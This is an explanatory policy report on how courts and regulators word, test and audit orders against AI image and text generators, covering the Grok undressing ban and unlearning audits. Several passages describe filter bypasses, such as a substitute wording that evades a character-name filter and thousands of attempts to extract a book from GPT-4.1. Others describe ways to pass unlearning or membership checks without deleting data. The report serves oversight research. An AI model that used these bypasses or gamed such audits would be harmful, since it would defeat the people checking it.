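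Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in February. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed sexualised images of real people without their consent. On 9 March, the day the two sides met, Offlimits had Grok turn a photograph of a real man into a sexualised video. According to the Amsterdam District Court, Grok did not check whether he had agreed. The court heard the case on 12 March.

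The companies replied that they had tried the same requests and Grok had refused. The judge was not convinced, and there is a good technical reason to agree. A model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. The companies had also seen examples of the output before the hearing, so they could have fixed those cases. They admitted that they had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such requests are illegal. The measures they described covered Grok on X and on its website but apparently not the separate Grok app.

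On 26 March the judge prohibited xAI from using Grok to undress people without their express consent and from producing child sexual abuse material. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks the ban on undressing. The companies had argued that users make the pictures and that Grok is only a tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent the images, whether or not it is liable for them.

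Because the order named a result, the judge could decide quickly, without working out which filter had failed or designing a better one. The judgment lists no technical expert among the people at the hearing. If every filter fails, the companies can still comply simply by removing the function.

xAI had ten working days after receiving the judgment to explain in writing how it had complied, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. Dutch law also gave the companies four weeks to appeal. It is unclear whether they did either, so the case is better evidence of how a court can word an order than of whether the order worked.

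### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's legislators also named a result. Since 1 August 2026, their law has prohibited website operators, software developers and others from letting users create certain realistic images of identifiable people. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the ban covers images showing an intimate body part that the original photo does not show.

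A company can check much of this by comparing the picture the user uploaded with the one the model made, but it still has to know what counts as intimate and what counts as realistic. xAI says the law could cover shirtless men and political satire. Its example, cited in TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), is an AI-generated picture of a current and a former American governor as sumo wrestlers. The Amsterdam order is harder to apply by comparing pictures, because neither picture shows whether the person consented.

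xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law. In the second ruling, on 4 September, the judge found that xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm during the lawsuit, and that it had waited too long to ask for emergency help.

That victory for the state lasted four weeks, until a federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional, and the pause doesn't show whether companies can comply.

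### What if one attempt in a million succeeds?

The Amsterdam order allows no failures. The judge held the companies to their claim that Grok could not produce the banned images, and noted that if the claim was true, they would never pay a penalty. A company that admitted its filter missed one attempt in a million could not tell from the judgment whether that was good enough.

The form of the penalty therefore matters a great deal. xAI must pay €100,000 for each day it breaks the ban, up to €10 million. Minnesota's law sets a penalty of up to $500,000 each time someone unlawfully accesses or downloads an image. Suppose people make 100,000 independent attempts a day for 100 days, both bans cover every attempt, and each image that gets through is downloaded once.

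| Attempts stopped | Banned images a day | Days with a breach, out of 100 | Amsterdam penalty | Minnesota's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 100 | €10 million | $50 billion |
| 99.99% | 10 | 100 | €10 million | $500 million |
| 99.999% | 1 | 63 | €6.3 million | $50 million |
| 99.9999% | 0.1 | 10 | €1 million | $5 million |

Under the daily penalty, a company saves money only when its safeguard is close to perfect. Improving it from 99 to 99.99 per cent prevents 99 of every 100 remaining images but saves the company nothing. Because the penalty is capped, a company could also fail completely for years and pay no more than €10 million. Under Minnesota's penalty, every improvement saves money, but the sums are so large that a cautious company might refuse any request to edit a photo of a person. xAI attacked the law using the figure in the first row, pointing out that 100,000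 images could cost $50 billion.

Legal systems can soften a strict result order. A Dutch judge can reduce or cancel a penalty if the company shows that it cannot comply. German courts fine a company only if it was at fault, and the Austrian order in the kino.to case left room for a similar defence. In each system, the company learns whether it did enough only after something has gone wrong.

Whether a strict order is fair depends mostly on what the company would have to give up to obey it. xAI could comply by removing a function that undresses people in images, which has few lawful uses. But if a court ordered a company to ensure its chatbot never output a copyrighted sentence, the only certain way to comply would be to switch off the chatbot. A judge could reasonably demand near-perfect compliance from xAI, but should accept a stated failure rate for copyrighted text.

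### Orders that apply only to some people

Offlimits (2026) claims that the Amsterdam ban applies worldwide. It argues that the judge banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands and that, because Grok does not check where anyone lives, xAI must switch the function off everywhere.

The judge's ban covers only people who live in the Netherlands. The Dutch text, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), records that Offlimits had asked for a ban on undressing people without consent, "in any event" those who live in the Netherlands. The judge left out "in any event" and rejected the rest of the claim. xAI would therefore not break this order if Grok undressed someone who lives in Canada.

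But Offlimits is largely right about the practical effect. The ban depends on where the person in the picture lives. Blocking Dutch users would not be enough, because somebody in Texas could upload a photo of a woman in Utrecht. xAI cannot tell from her face where she lives. It could ask the user, who may lie or not know, or compare every upload with a database of Dutch faces, which would itself seriously invade privacy. It could also require reliable proof of consent for every picture, which would make residence irrelevant. Otherwise, the only safe course is to disable the function for everyone.

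Dutch residents make up about one in 450 of the world's people, so a ban that protects them this way also affects a huge number of other pictures. That is a weak objection here, because few people have a good claim to make sexual images of foreigners without their consent. It would be stronger if the ban covered content that is lawful in most countries, such as insults to a king.

The part about child sexual abuse material is instead limited to what xAI makes or shows in the Netherlands, because the children in these pictures may be fictional and have no country of residence. The judge also found that a Dutch court had no jurisdiction over how X's American company spreads pictures of fictional people outside the Netherlands. A company can apply a limit based on place fairly well by checking where users connect from, although some will disguise their location.

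Whether a company can apply an order selectively depends on what it knows, as the table shows.

| Order or request | What it covers | What the company has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, undressing | Pictures of Dutch residents | Where the person in the picture lives, and whether they consented |
| Amsterdam, child sexual abuse material | Acts in the Netherlands | Roughly where the user is |
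| US directive to Anthropic | Access by foreign nationals | Each user's nationality |
| Jess Asato's request in London | Manipulated images of her | Whether she is the person in the picture |

Anthropic could not apply its order only to foreigners. The Commerce Department issued the directive in June 2026, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, and it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Checking users' locations would not have helped, because many foreigners live in the United States and many Americans live abroad. Anthropic had to withdraw both models completely, which also cut off every American customer.

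The eventual solution, a classifier that blocked one bypass, had nothing to do with nationality. If the government wanted to close that bypass, an order to close it would have described the problem better. Officials may have wanted an immediate cut-off while Anthropic worked on the classifier, and they were using export-control powers, which are about foreigners. But they could still have stated from the start what Anthropic had to do to get the models back.

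Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains when it may start again. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The London request is narrower. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to make xAI adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her. A court can easily define that result, because it concerns one person who has plainly not consented. But to achieve it, xAI would have to either keep reference photos of Asato and compare them with every uploaded face, or block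 such edits for everybody. A technical measure would also be hard to make permanent, since xAI regularly replaces its models. "Permanent" makes more sense as a description of how long the duty lasts.

### How specific an order has to be

American judges cannot order a company merely to obey the law. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction must state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, without referring to another document. The US Supreme Court explained in *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974) that this requirement protects people from punishment under an order too vague to understand.

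The rule requires detail about the conduct, and a judge can describe a result in detail, even though the rule seems to favour method orders. "Do not produce infringing text" is vague, but "Do not output more than 20 consecutive words from the songs listed below" is specific, although it names no technique. The order that Napster block every listed song was specific in the same way. A method order can also be vague, for example if it requires "reasonable filters".

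Specific wording makes it easier to obey an order literally while defeating its purpose. Apple did this in its dispute with the games company Epic, according to the judge who held it in contempt in April 2025. An injunction had told Apple to let app developers link to payment pages outside its App Store, but had not mentioned commissions. Apple allowed the links, then charged a commission of up to 27 per cent on purchases made through them, which removed most of the reason to use them.

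An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but thought Apple might be entitled to some commission. Apple has taken the case to the Supreme Court, and the question of whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction is still pending. Apple argues that nobody should be punished for something the order did not forbid. The reply is that no judge can foresee every trick, and that a company acting in good faith can ask the court what an unclear order means.

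The answer will most affect orders that name a method. Suppose an American judge orders a company to block the word "Ultraman", and the company does so but knows that "Tiga" produces the same pictures. If the spirit of the order counts, the company may be in contempt. If only the words count, it has complied, and the copyright owner has to go back to court for each new word. A ruling for Apple would therefore give judges a strong reason to name the result in the order.

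German courts apply a settled doctrine called the *Kerntheorie*, or core theory. An injunction against one act also covers other acts that are the same in their essential features, so a company cannot escape it by making small changes. In the GEMA case, OpenAI therefore cannot avoid the injunction by slightly altering the lyrics. The doctrine covers only variations on what the court has judged, so the injunction does not extend to other songs the claimant might own. Breaching an injunction can cost a company up to €250,000.

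The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar distinction in 2019, in a case about Facebook insults to the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek. It held that a court can order a host to remove posts equivalent to one already judged unlawful, and that EU law does not prevent the court from ordering this worldwide. But the order must identify the unlawful content precisely enough that the host can rely on automated tools and does not have to make its own legal assessment.

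That test is useful for AI orders too, even though an AI company is more than a host. Software can find a lyric with five changed words, but it cannot decide whether a parody is fair use or whether a person consented to a picture. If an order depends on such a judgement, the drafter should say who makes it and what the company should do when it doesn't know. The Amsterdam order partly does this by requiring *express* consent, so a company without proof of consent should refuse.

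### The case for imperfect measures

Courts have long ordered measures they know people can get around. The best evidence on whether this is worthwhile comes from orders that made internet providers block pirate websites. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied several rounds of blocking in Britain. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users mostly moved to other pirate sites or disguised their connections, and paid streaming services gained no measurable traffic.

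Blocking many sites at once worked better than blocking one. After British providers blocked 53 sites in November 2014, visits to those sites fell by about 90 per cent. Total piracy among the affected users fell by 22 per cent, and their visits to paid streaming services rose by 6 per cent. These findings call for some caution because the film industry has helped to fund the research centre where Smith and Telang work. But their result for a single site agrees with a 2014 Dutch study by Joost Poort and colleagues, which found that blocking The Pirate Bay had no lasting effect on how many people downloaded from illegal sources.

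A court that looked only at the blocked sites would have put the measure's effect at 90 per cent instead of 22. Similarly, if xAI stopped every undressing request, some users would switch to other apps or to an open-weight model. An order against one company resembles the block on The Pirate Bay, while a law like Minnesota's, which covers every service, is closer to the block on 53 sites. The comparison probably understates what an order against Grok could do, because Grok was built into the network where the victims' photos already were. Many people who undressed a stranger with a click would not have installed another program to do it.

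Dutch judges have disagreed about how effective a measure must be. In January 2014 an appeal court in The Hague lifted the block on The Pirate Bay because it did not work well enough. The Dutch Supreme Court later overturned that judgment, following the kino.to ruling that a measure can be enough even if it only discourages people.

This reasoning suits harms that add up. If a fifth of piracy stops, film companies avoid roughly a fifth of their losses. If a filter stops nine in ten undressing images, far fewer people suffer, though it doesn't help the people in the images it misses. The reasoning is much weaker where a single success can do most of the damage, as with instructions for a biological weapon, because the person who gets them can pass them on.

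Website blocking also shows how a named method can harm bystanders. In August 2022, Austrian internet providers obeyed demands to block pirate sites by their numerical internet addresses. Some of those addresses belonged to Cloudflare, a company that serves many websites from the same address. Thousands of unrelated sites became unreachable, even though the providers had used the specified method correctly. If the order had also prohibited the blocking of lawful sites, somebody would have had a duty to check for them first.

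### Orders that combine the two

An English judge found a compromise in 2011, when film studios asked for a block on the pirate site Newzbin2. He ordered the internet provider BT to block the site's addresses and stated that using BT's existing filter, Cleanfeed, would be enough to comply. BT also had to block new addresses as the studios reported them, and either side could ask the court to change the order. BT therefore knew what it had to do, and the studios did not need a new lawsuit each time Newzbin2 changed addresses.

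An AI order could copy most of this. In the Guangzhou case, the court could have prohibited recognisable pictures of Ultraman, required a name filter as a minimum, and given the company five working days to fix any failure the licensee reported. The fix would have to deal with the picture as well as the words that produced it, because users could keep finding new phrases to replace the blocked ones, whereas a pirate site has only a few addresses at a time.

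An order should require a minimum safeguard without treating it as sufficient. If a name filter is enough to comply, the company has no reason to check its pictures. Requiring the filter while leaving open whether it is enough makes the company keep looking for better safeguards, but the company loses the certainty that BT had. A judge can reduce that uncertainty by setting a maximum failure rate and reviewing that rate when the company releases a new model.

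In a few cases an order should name the method. Provenance marks are useful only if other companies' software can read them, so regulators have good reason to prescribe a common format. If a company holds stolen files, an order to delete them names both the method and the result. In an emergency, a regulator may have to order a complete shutdown before anybody understands the fault. Such an order should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons, and the regulator should state in the order what evidence would end it sooner.

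## How can anyone check that an order has been obeyed?

A single banned picture disproves a company's claim that its model never makes such pictures, but no number of refusals can prove the claim, because the next request may succeed. Testers can only show that failures are probably rarer than some limit, which depends on how many tests they ran and what they asked for.

### Who supplies the proof

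| Proof | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company's certificate | Who is responsible if the statement is false | Anything the company did not check or mention |
| Company's compliance report | Which safeguards it runs, and its own test results | Tests it did not run or left out |
| Opposing party's tests | That a safeguard can fail | How often it fails |
| Regulator's test set | Whether different companies meet the same standard | Requests outside the set |
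| Independent audit | Whether the company's records, tests and statements agree | Whatever the auditor could not see |

A certificate takes little work to produce. It is most useful when only the company knows the facts, such as how many copies of a model exist. If an executive signs it under oath, a court can punish a lie. But a true certificate can still leave out a lot, such as how many models Clarifai had trained on the OkCupid photos. A court can prevent some of these omissions by listing what the certificate must cover, including every model trained on the data, every backup and everyone who received a copy.

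Compliance reports contain more detail, but the company chooses the tests. If it reports that it blocked 99.98 per cent of attempts, a judge also needs to know how many attempts there were, who wrote them and which version of the model received them.

Opponents have a strong reason to look for failures, so they are good at finding them. Offlimits needed only one video to contradict xAI's lawyers. But one failure doesn't show how often a safeguard fails. A claimant who shows a judge ten copied lyrics may have needed ten requests or ten thousand to get them, so each side should record every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones.

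### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a tester sends 3,000 requests for banned content and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

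| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

A service that handles 10 million such requests a day could therefore pass 3,000 tests and still fail up to 10,000 times a day. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16 per cent.

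The result also depends on which requests the tester picks. On most services, few people ask for anything banned. If one request in 10,000 is for banned content, a random sample of 3,000 requests from the service's traffic has a 74 per cent chance of containing none, so a service with no filter would probably pass. It is better to sample only requests for banned content. If the service receives 1,000 of those a day, an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate means up to about one failure a day.

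The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester sends "draw Ultraman" 3,000 times with different punctuation, the results reveal little about how the system would respond to "Tiga".

Random tests measure how a safeguard handles typical requests, but a determined user looks for its weakest point. The researchers who extracted part of a Harry Potter book from GPT-4.1 got past its first refusal after 5,179 attempts. If each attempt had a one in 5,179 chance of success, a test with 3,000 attempts would have a 56 per cent chance of finding no failure. Once somebody publishes a wording that works, anyone can use it. To learn how well a safeguard resists determined users, a regulator has to let skilled testers attack it for a stated time with stated access. Their results are useful evidence, but nobody can use them to calculate how often the safeguard fails for ordinary users.

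### China's test questions

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a Chinese national standard, sets sample sizes and pass marks for generative AI. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is written for companies that offer AI services to the public, though regulators and outside testers can use it too.

| What the test measures | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
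|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people, and at least 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90 per cent mark is in the main text, while the other figures are in an appendix of reference methods. The last test counts false positives.

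The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any further processing, so the test measures the model without its output filters. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, but users may see fewer bad answers than that once the filters are applied.

An overall score can also hide complete failure on one subject. The questions cover 31 types of risk, including infringement of intellectual property, which must have at least 20 questions. If a bank of 2,000 questions has exactly 20 on infringement, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model could draw Ultraman in response to all ten and still score 99 per cent. A copyright owner would need a separate pass mark for that subject.

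The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. This is a sensible way to develop a model, but the second test proves little if it repeats the same questions, because the model may have learned to handle those and little else. The standard does not require different questions for the final test, but it does call for monthly updates to the test banks, which helps if the new questions differ enough from the old ones. A regulator could also keep some questions secret. If a model then does much better on the published questions than on similar secret ones, the company has probably trained it on the published ones.

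CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Did the company use the data?

Some orders concern a model's training data. If an auditor has complete training records, the simplest check is to search them. Outsiders usually don't have these records, so researchers have developed membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data.

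Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, but also to ordinary, predictable phrases. Stronger tests therefore compare the suspect model with many smaller or similar models trained for the purpose, some with the disputed text and some without, to see which group it resembles.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models with up to a billion weights. They measured how often the membership inference test scored a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Under normal training conditions, the test never reached 70 per cent, and on the largest model it reached only 55 per cent. It worked better when a model had seen each text twice, so a song that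 appears on hundreds of websites may be easier to detect than one person's blog post. They also found no correlation between how detectable a text was and how easily they could extract it from the model.

An average like this can hide how often a test would lead to a false accusation against a company. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should instead report how many training texts a test finds while wrongly flagging at most one in 1,000 texts that weren't used in training. Most earlier methods did badly by that measure.

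Newer methods still miss most training texts. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a method tested on a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B identified 12.4 per cent of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, more than twice as many as the next best method. At these rates, if an investigator checked 100,000 texts, of which the company had used 1,000, the method would correctly flag about 124 texts and wrongly flag 990, so almost nine in ten of the flagged texts would be ones the company had not used.

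*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a method designed to limit the share of accusations that are false. But *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders cannot establish the false-positive rate of any membership inference test for a commercial model. They would need to know how the same model would behave if the company had left the text out of training. They don't know the full training data, and retraining the model would cost too much.

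Researchers often compare the disputed text with text written after the model's training ended, but this test may only detect which text is newer. Comparing a published book with its author's unpublished drafts avoids that problem, although other people quote and review published books, and a model can learn from those quotations and reviews without having trained on the book itself.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests also frequently flag texts or images that merely resemble the training data. A company accused on such evidence could challenge it in court by running the auditor's test on similar material it had never used and showing the judge the false alarms.

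Publishers can get much better evidence if they prepare for it. In an example from the 2024 paper on training-data proofs, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. It later ranks that number among all one billion possibilities by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model did not learn from the article, the number has only a one in a million chance of ranking in the top 1,000. This method cannot help with the old songs in the Munich case, because the publisher must add the number before training. For those songs, the best evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces, which shows that it learned from some copy of the song, but not which copy.

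### Has the model forgotten it?

A company may try to prove that it has removed someone's data from a model by offering a membership test, which checks whether the model was trained on a given text. A negative result is weak evidence, because a test that detects only 12 per cent of the texts a model was trained on will miss the rest even if the company has removed nothing.

Companies can also choose tests that their models will pass. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available checks and notes that a model may pass one and fail another. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a dishonest company could adjust a model to pass a membership test without unlearning anything.

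Stricter checks require preparation or detailed records. A person can put specially marked examples into their data, ask the company to delete the data and see whether the model still reacts to the marks. Or the company can record each step of retraining so that an auditor can repeat it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) that a dishonest company could pass both checks and still keep information from the deleted data. They did not accuse any real company of doing this. Their result means that an auditor who successfully repeats every step has confirmed how the company retrained the model, but not that the information is gone.

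In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) looked for a way to make a model forget data and also give the person who requested the deletion evidence of it. They compared 11 methods on four criteria: forgetting the data, keeping other knowledge, not revealing which data had been removed, and producing that evidence. None met all four. Three failed only because they damaged the model's other knowledge.

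The audit score measured how much less probable a model found the text it was asked to forget after unlearning, compared with text it was supposed to keep. Models were then trained to increase this difference. In the final system, the original model drafts an answer, and a program rejects drafts that score too much like the forgotten data. This is in effect an output filter. It improved the results considerably, but the original model still has the data in its weights. A regulator who accepted the audit score as proof of deletion would approve a system that had deleted nothing from that model.

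An auditor with access to the weights can try harder to recover the data, for example by fine-tuning the model on related facts or compressing it, as in the experiments on forgotten material. If the auditor recovers the data, the company has failed to remove it. Otherwise, the auditor has better evidence of removal than a membership test provides, but can't be certain that the data is gone.

### How often should a regulator check?

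Checks cost money, and a company that expects few of them may do less. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, modelled this as a game between a regulator and a company that has received deletion requests. The regulator chooses how many checks to run, *m*. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, expressed as a number ε, which is zero for complete removal and grows as the company does less. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, but a company that fails any check pays a fine and has to unlearn properly. In the simplest version, the chance of catching it is:

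1 − e<sup>−*m*ε</sup>

If ε is 0.1, ten checks catch the company 63 per cent of the time and 30 catch it 95 per cent. If ε is 1, three checks are enough for 95 per cent.

The researchers found that a regulator may do best to run fewer checks as deletion requests increase. With more data to remove, thorough unlearning damages the model more, so the company unlearns less thoroughly and becomes easier to catch. This holds only when fines are high and there are already many requests. Otherwise, the regulator does best to run more checks as requests increase. The researchers think this may help explain why China reduced some privacy audits in 2025 while several European countries increased theirs, but those changes could easily have other causes. They also found that each further increase in fines improves compliance less.

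The model also shows that the regulator does better if it announces the number of checks in advance. But the model counts income from fines as a benefit to the regulator, alongside compliance. A regulator that cares enough about income will announce fewer checks, and the company will then unlearn less, which leaves the regulator better off but not the people who asked for deletion.

The model also assumes that the checks are independent and that the regulator has the best possible test and knows how much unlearning harms the company's model. The simplest version leaves out false alarms. If each check wrongly fails an honest company 5 per cent of the time and a single failure counts as a breach, an honest company has a 64 per cent chance of being found in breach after 20 checks. A regulator that wants to run many checks therefore needs a very low false-positive rate, or a rule that allows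 for a few failures.

Lin and colleagues report that announced checks improved the regulator's overall result by up to 2,549 per cent over an existing approach. They calculated this using a model with 7,850 weights that recognises handwritten digits, so the figure cannot be applied to audits of large language models. The paper is more useful for showing how a company may change its behaviour in response to the checks.

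### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who can only send requests to a model can learn little more than a user can. With training records, the auditor can check whether the company used a file, and with logs, the auditor can find failures that happened to real users. With the weights, the auditor can test whether material removed from the model returns. The auditor should also record a hash of the weights and compare it with a hash of the model running on the company's servers, because otherwise the company could submit a safer model for testing than the one it offers to the public.

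Each kind of access creates a confidentiality problem. Logs contain private conversations, training records may contain trade secrets, and stolen weights would let someone run the model without its filters. The auditor can examine the weights on the company's premises, and the company can remove names from a sample of logs. But the auditor should choose the sample, or at least check how the company drew it, because the company could leave out the worst days.

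A test result also goes out of date. Companies therefore use regression tests, which repeat old tests on each new version to check whether anything has got worse. A good set of tests would include every past bypass, such as "Tiga" in the Guangzhou case, as well as new requests. The Chinese standard requires companies to organise another safety assessment after "important" updates, which leaves some room for argument about which updates are important.

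Regression tests could also give a measurable meaning to Anthropic's promise not to "materially diminish" its lyrics guardrails. Suppose the parties sent 3,000 requests for lyrics to each of the old and new versions. If the failure rate had doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, they would expect about 30 failures from the old version and 60 from the new, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With 300 requests to each, they would expect about three and six, a difference that chance could easily produce. The parties would still have to agree on a baseline and on how large an increase counts as material.

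### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois has passed the first US state law that requires independent audits of the most advanced AI models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the annual audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Similar laws in California and New York require companies to publish their safety practices but not to have them audited. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new requirement with the audit duties for online content in the EU's Digital Services Act and a South Carolina law on children's services.

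The company chooses and pays its auditor, which is a weakness. To reduce it, the law bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor must also have relevant expertise. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Violating the law's main duties can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

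The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. This is a reasonable compromise for secret documents, but an auditor who can't take notes may struggle to support a critical finding later.

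The safety audits are narrow in scope. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards, so a company with modest standards could pass easily. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore approve a company without testing whether its chatbot reproduces song lyrics or undresses people in photographs. A court that wants those safeguards audited has to order the audit itself, and it could borrow the Illinois rules on independence, payment and access.

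## Where can judges and regulators get sound technical advice?

A judge who asks how often a filter fails usually hears two answers, one from each side's paid expert. Courts can also appoint their own advisers, and regulators can hire engineers or consult outside panels. But it is hard to find people who understand a particular model and have no stake in the answer, because most of those who know it well work for the company that built it.

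### Experts hired by the parties

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert in a US federal court to show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The other side can then cross-examine the expert, which is a good way to expose a weak test. If a company's expert reports that a filter stopped 99 per cent of requests for a character, the character's owner can ask how many of those requests left out the name.

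The parties to a case choose which experts the judge hears. Suppose ten competent engineers estimate a filter's failure rate, and their answers range from 1 to 20 per cent, with most near 5. The company will call the engineer who said 1, and the claimant will call the one who said 20. Both engineers may be honest, but a judge who splits the difference will arrive at about 10 per cent, twice what most of the ten believe.

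Experts on the two sides also rarely see the same evidence. In the Californian lyrics case, Anthropic and the music publishers argued in 2025 over how many of Claude's conversations the company should hand over. Anthropic submitted a supporting statement from one of its own data scientists. The statement cited a real article with the wrong title and authors, because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the reference. The magistrate judge struck out the paragraph that relied on the article.

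Other experts have had similar trouble. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. A British judge has told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, as the Civil Justice Council had recommended (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). Disclosure helps because it lets the other side check whether the expert understands the report well enough to defend it.

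Expert reports also take weeks or months and can cost more than a small claimant hopes to win. SCLA, the company that sued over Ultraman in Guangzhou, received about $1,400. Urgent cases may have no expert, as in Amsterdam, where the judge ruled on Grok two weeks after the hearing.

### What American judges read about AI

The Federal Judicial Center, which does research and training for the US federal courts, gives judges a handbook called the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Its fourth edition appeared in December 2025, the first update in 15 years. The new chapters cover computer science, AI and climate science, according to Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*.

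In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) warn that "the field will change before this reference guide goes to print", so they focus on questions judges can ask that should stay useful as systems change. These include what the system was trained to identify, how often it produces false positives and false negatives, and whether anyone keeps its accuracy figures up to date. An expert who can't answer such questions may not be qualified to testify about that system.

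Much of this advice concerns AI output offered as evidence, such as a face-recognition match, but a judge can ask the same questions about a safeguard. Baker and Hobart point out that an error rate measured in a laboratory may not hold for the people a system is used on in practice. Likewise, a classifier tested on English requests may do much worse on Malay ones. Baker and Hobart also advise judges to examine each application separately, and perhaps again later, because many systems change. A ruling that one company's filter worked in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about another company's filter, or about the same company's next model.

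A program for diagnosing tuberculosis shows why outsiders should check a test. Researchers at Stanford built the program to read chest X-rays, and it appeared to do better than doctors. Other scientists then found that it sometimes gave a higher score when the picture came from a portable X-ray machine. Hospitals use those machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the program was partly relying on the type of machine to identify sick people. A copyright classifier could similarly learn to detect a studio's logo, and then miss pictures of the studio's characters that don't include it.

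Companies often object that such checks would reveal trade secrets. Baker and Hobart are sceptical when a party refuses to show even the court how its system works, because a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and how they may use it.

The handbook has drawn political opposition over a different chapter, on climate science. In late January 2026, Republican state attorneys general demanded that the Federal Judicial Center withdraw the chapter. About a week later, the center's director told them in a one-sentence letter that it had done so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The National Academy of Sciences, which helps produce the handbook, removed the chapter from its own website in August and promised an independent review. President Trump had by then threatened the National Academies'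 funding, according to *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026).

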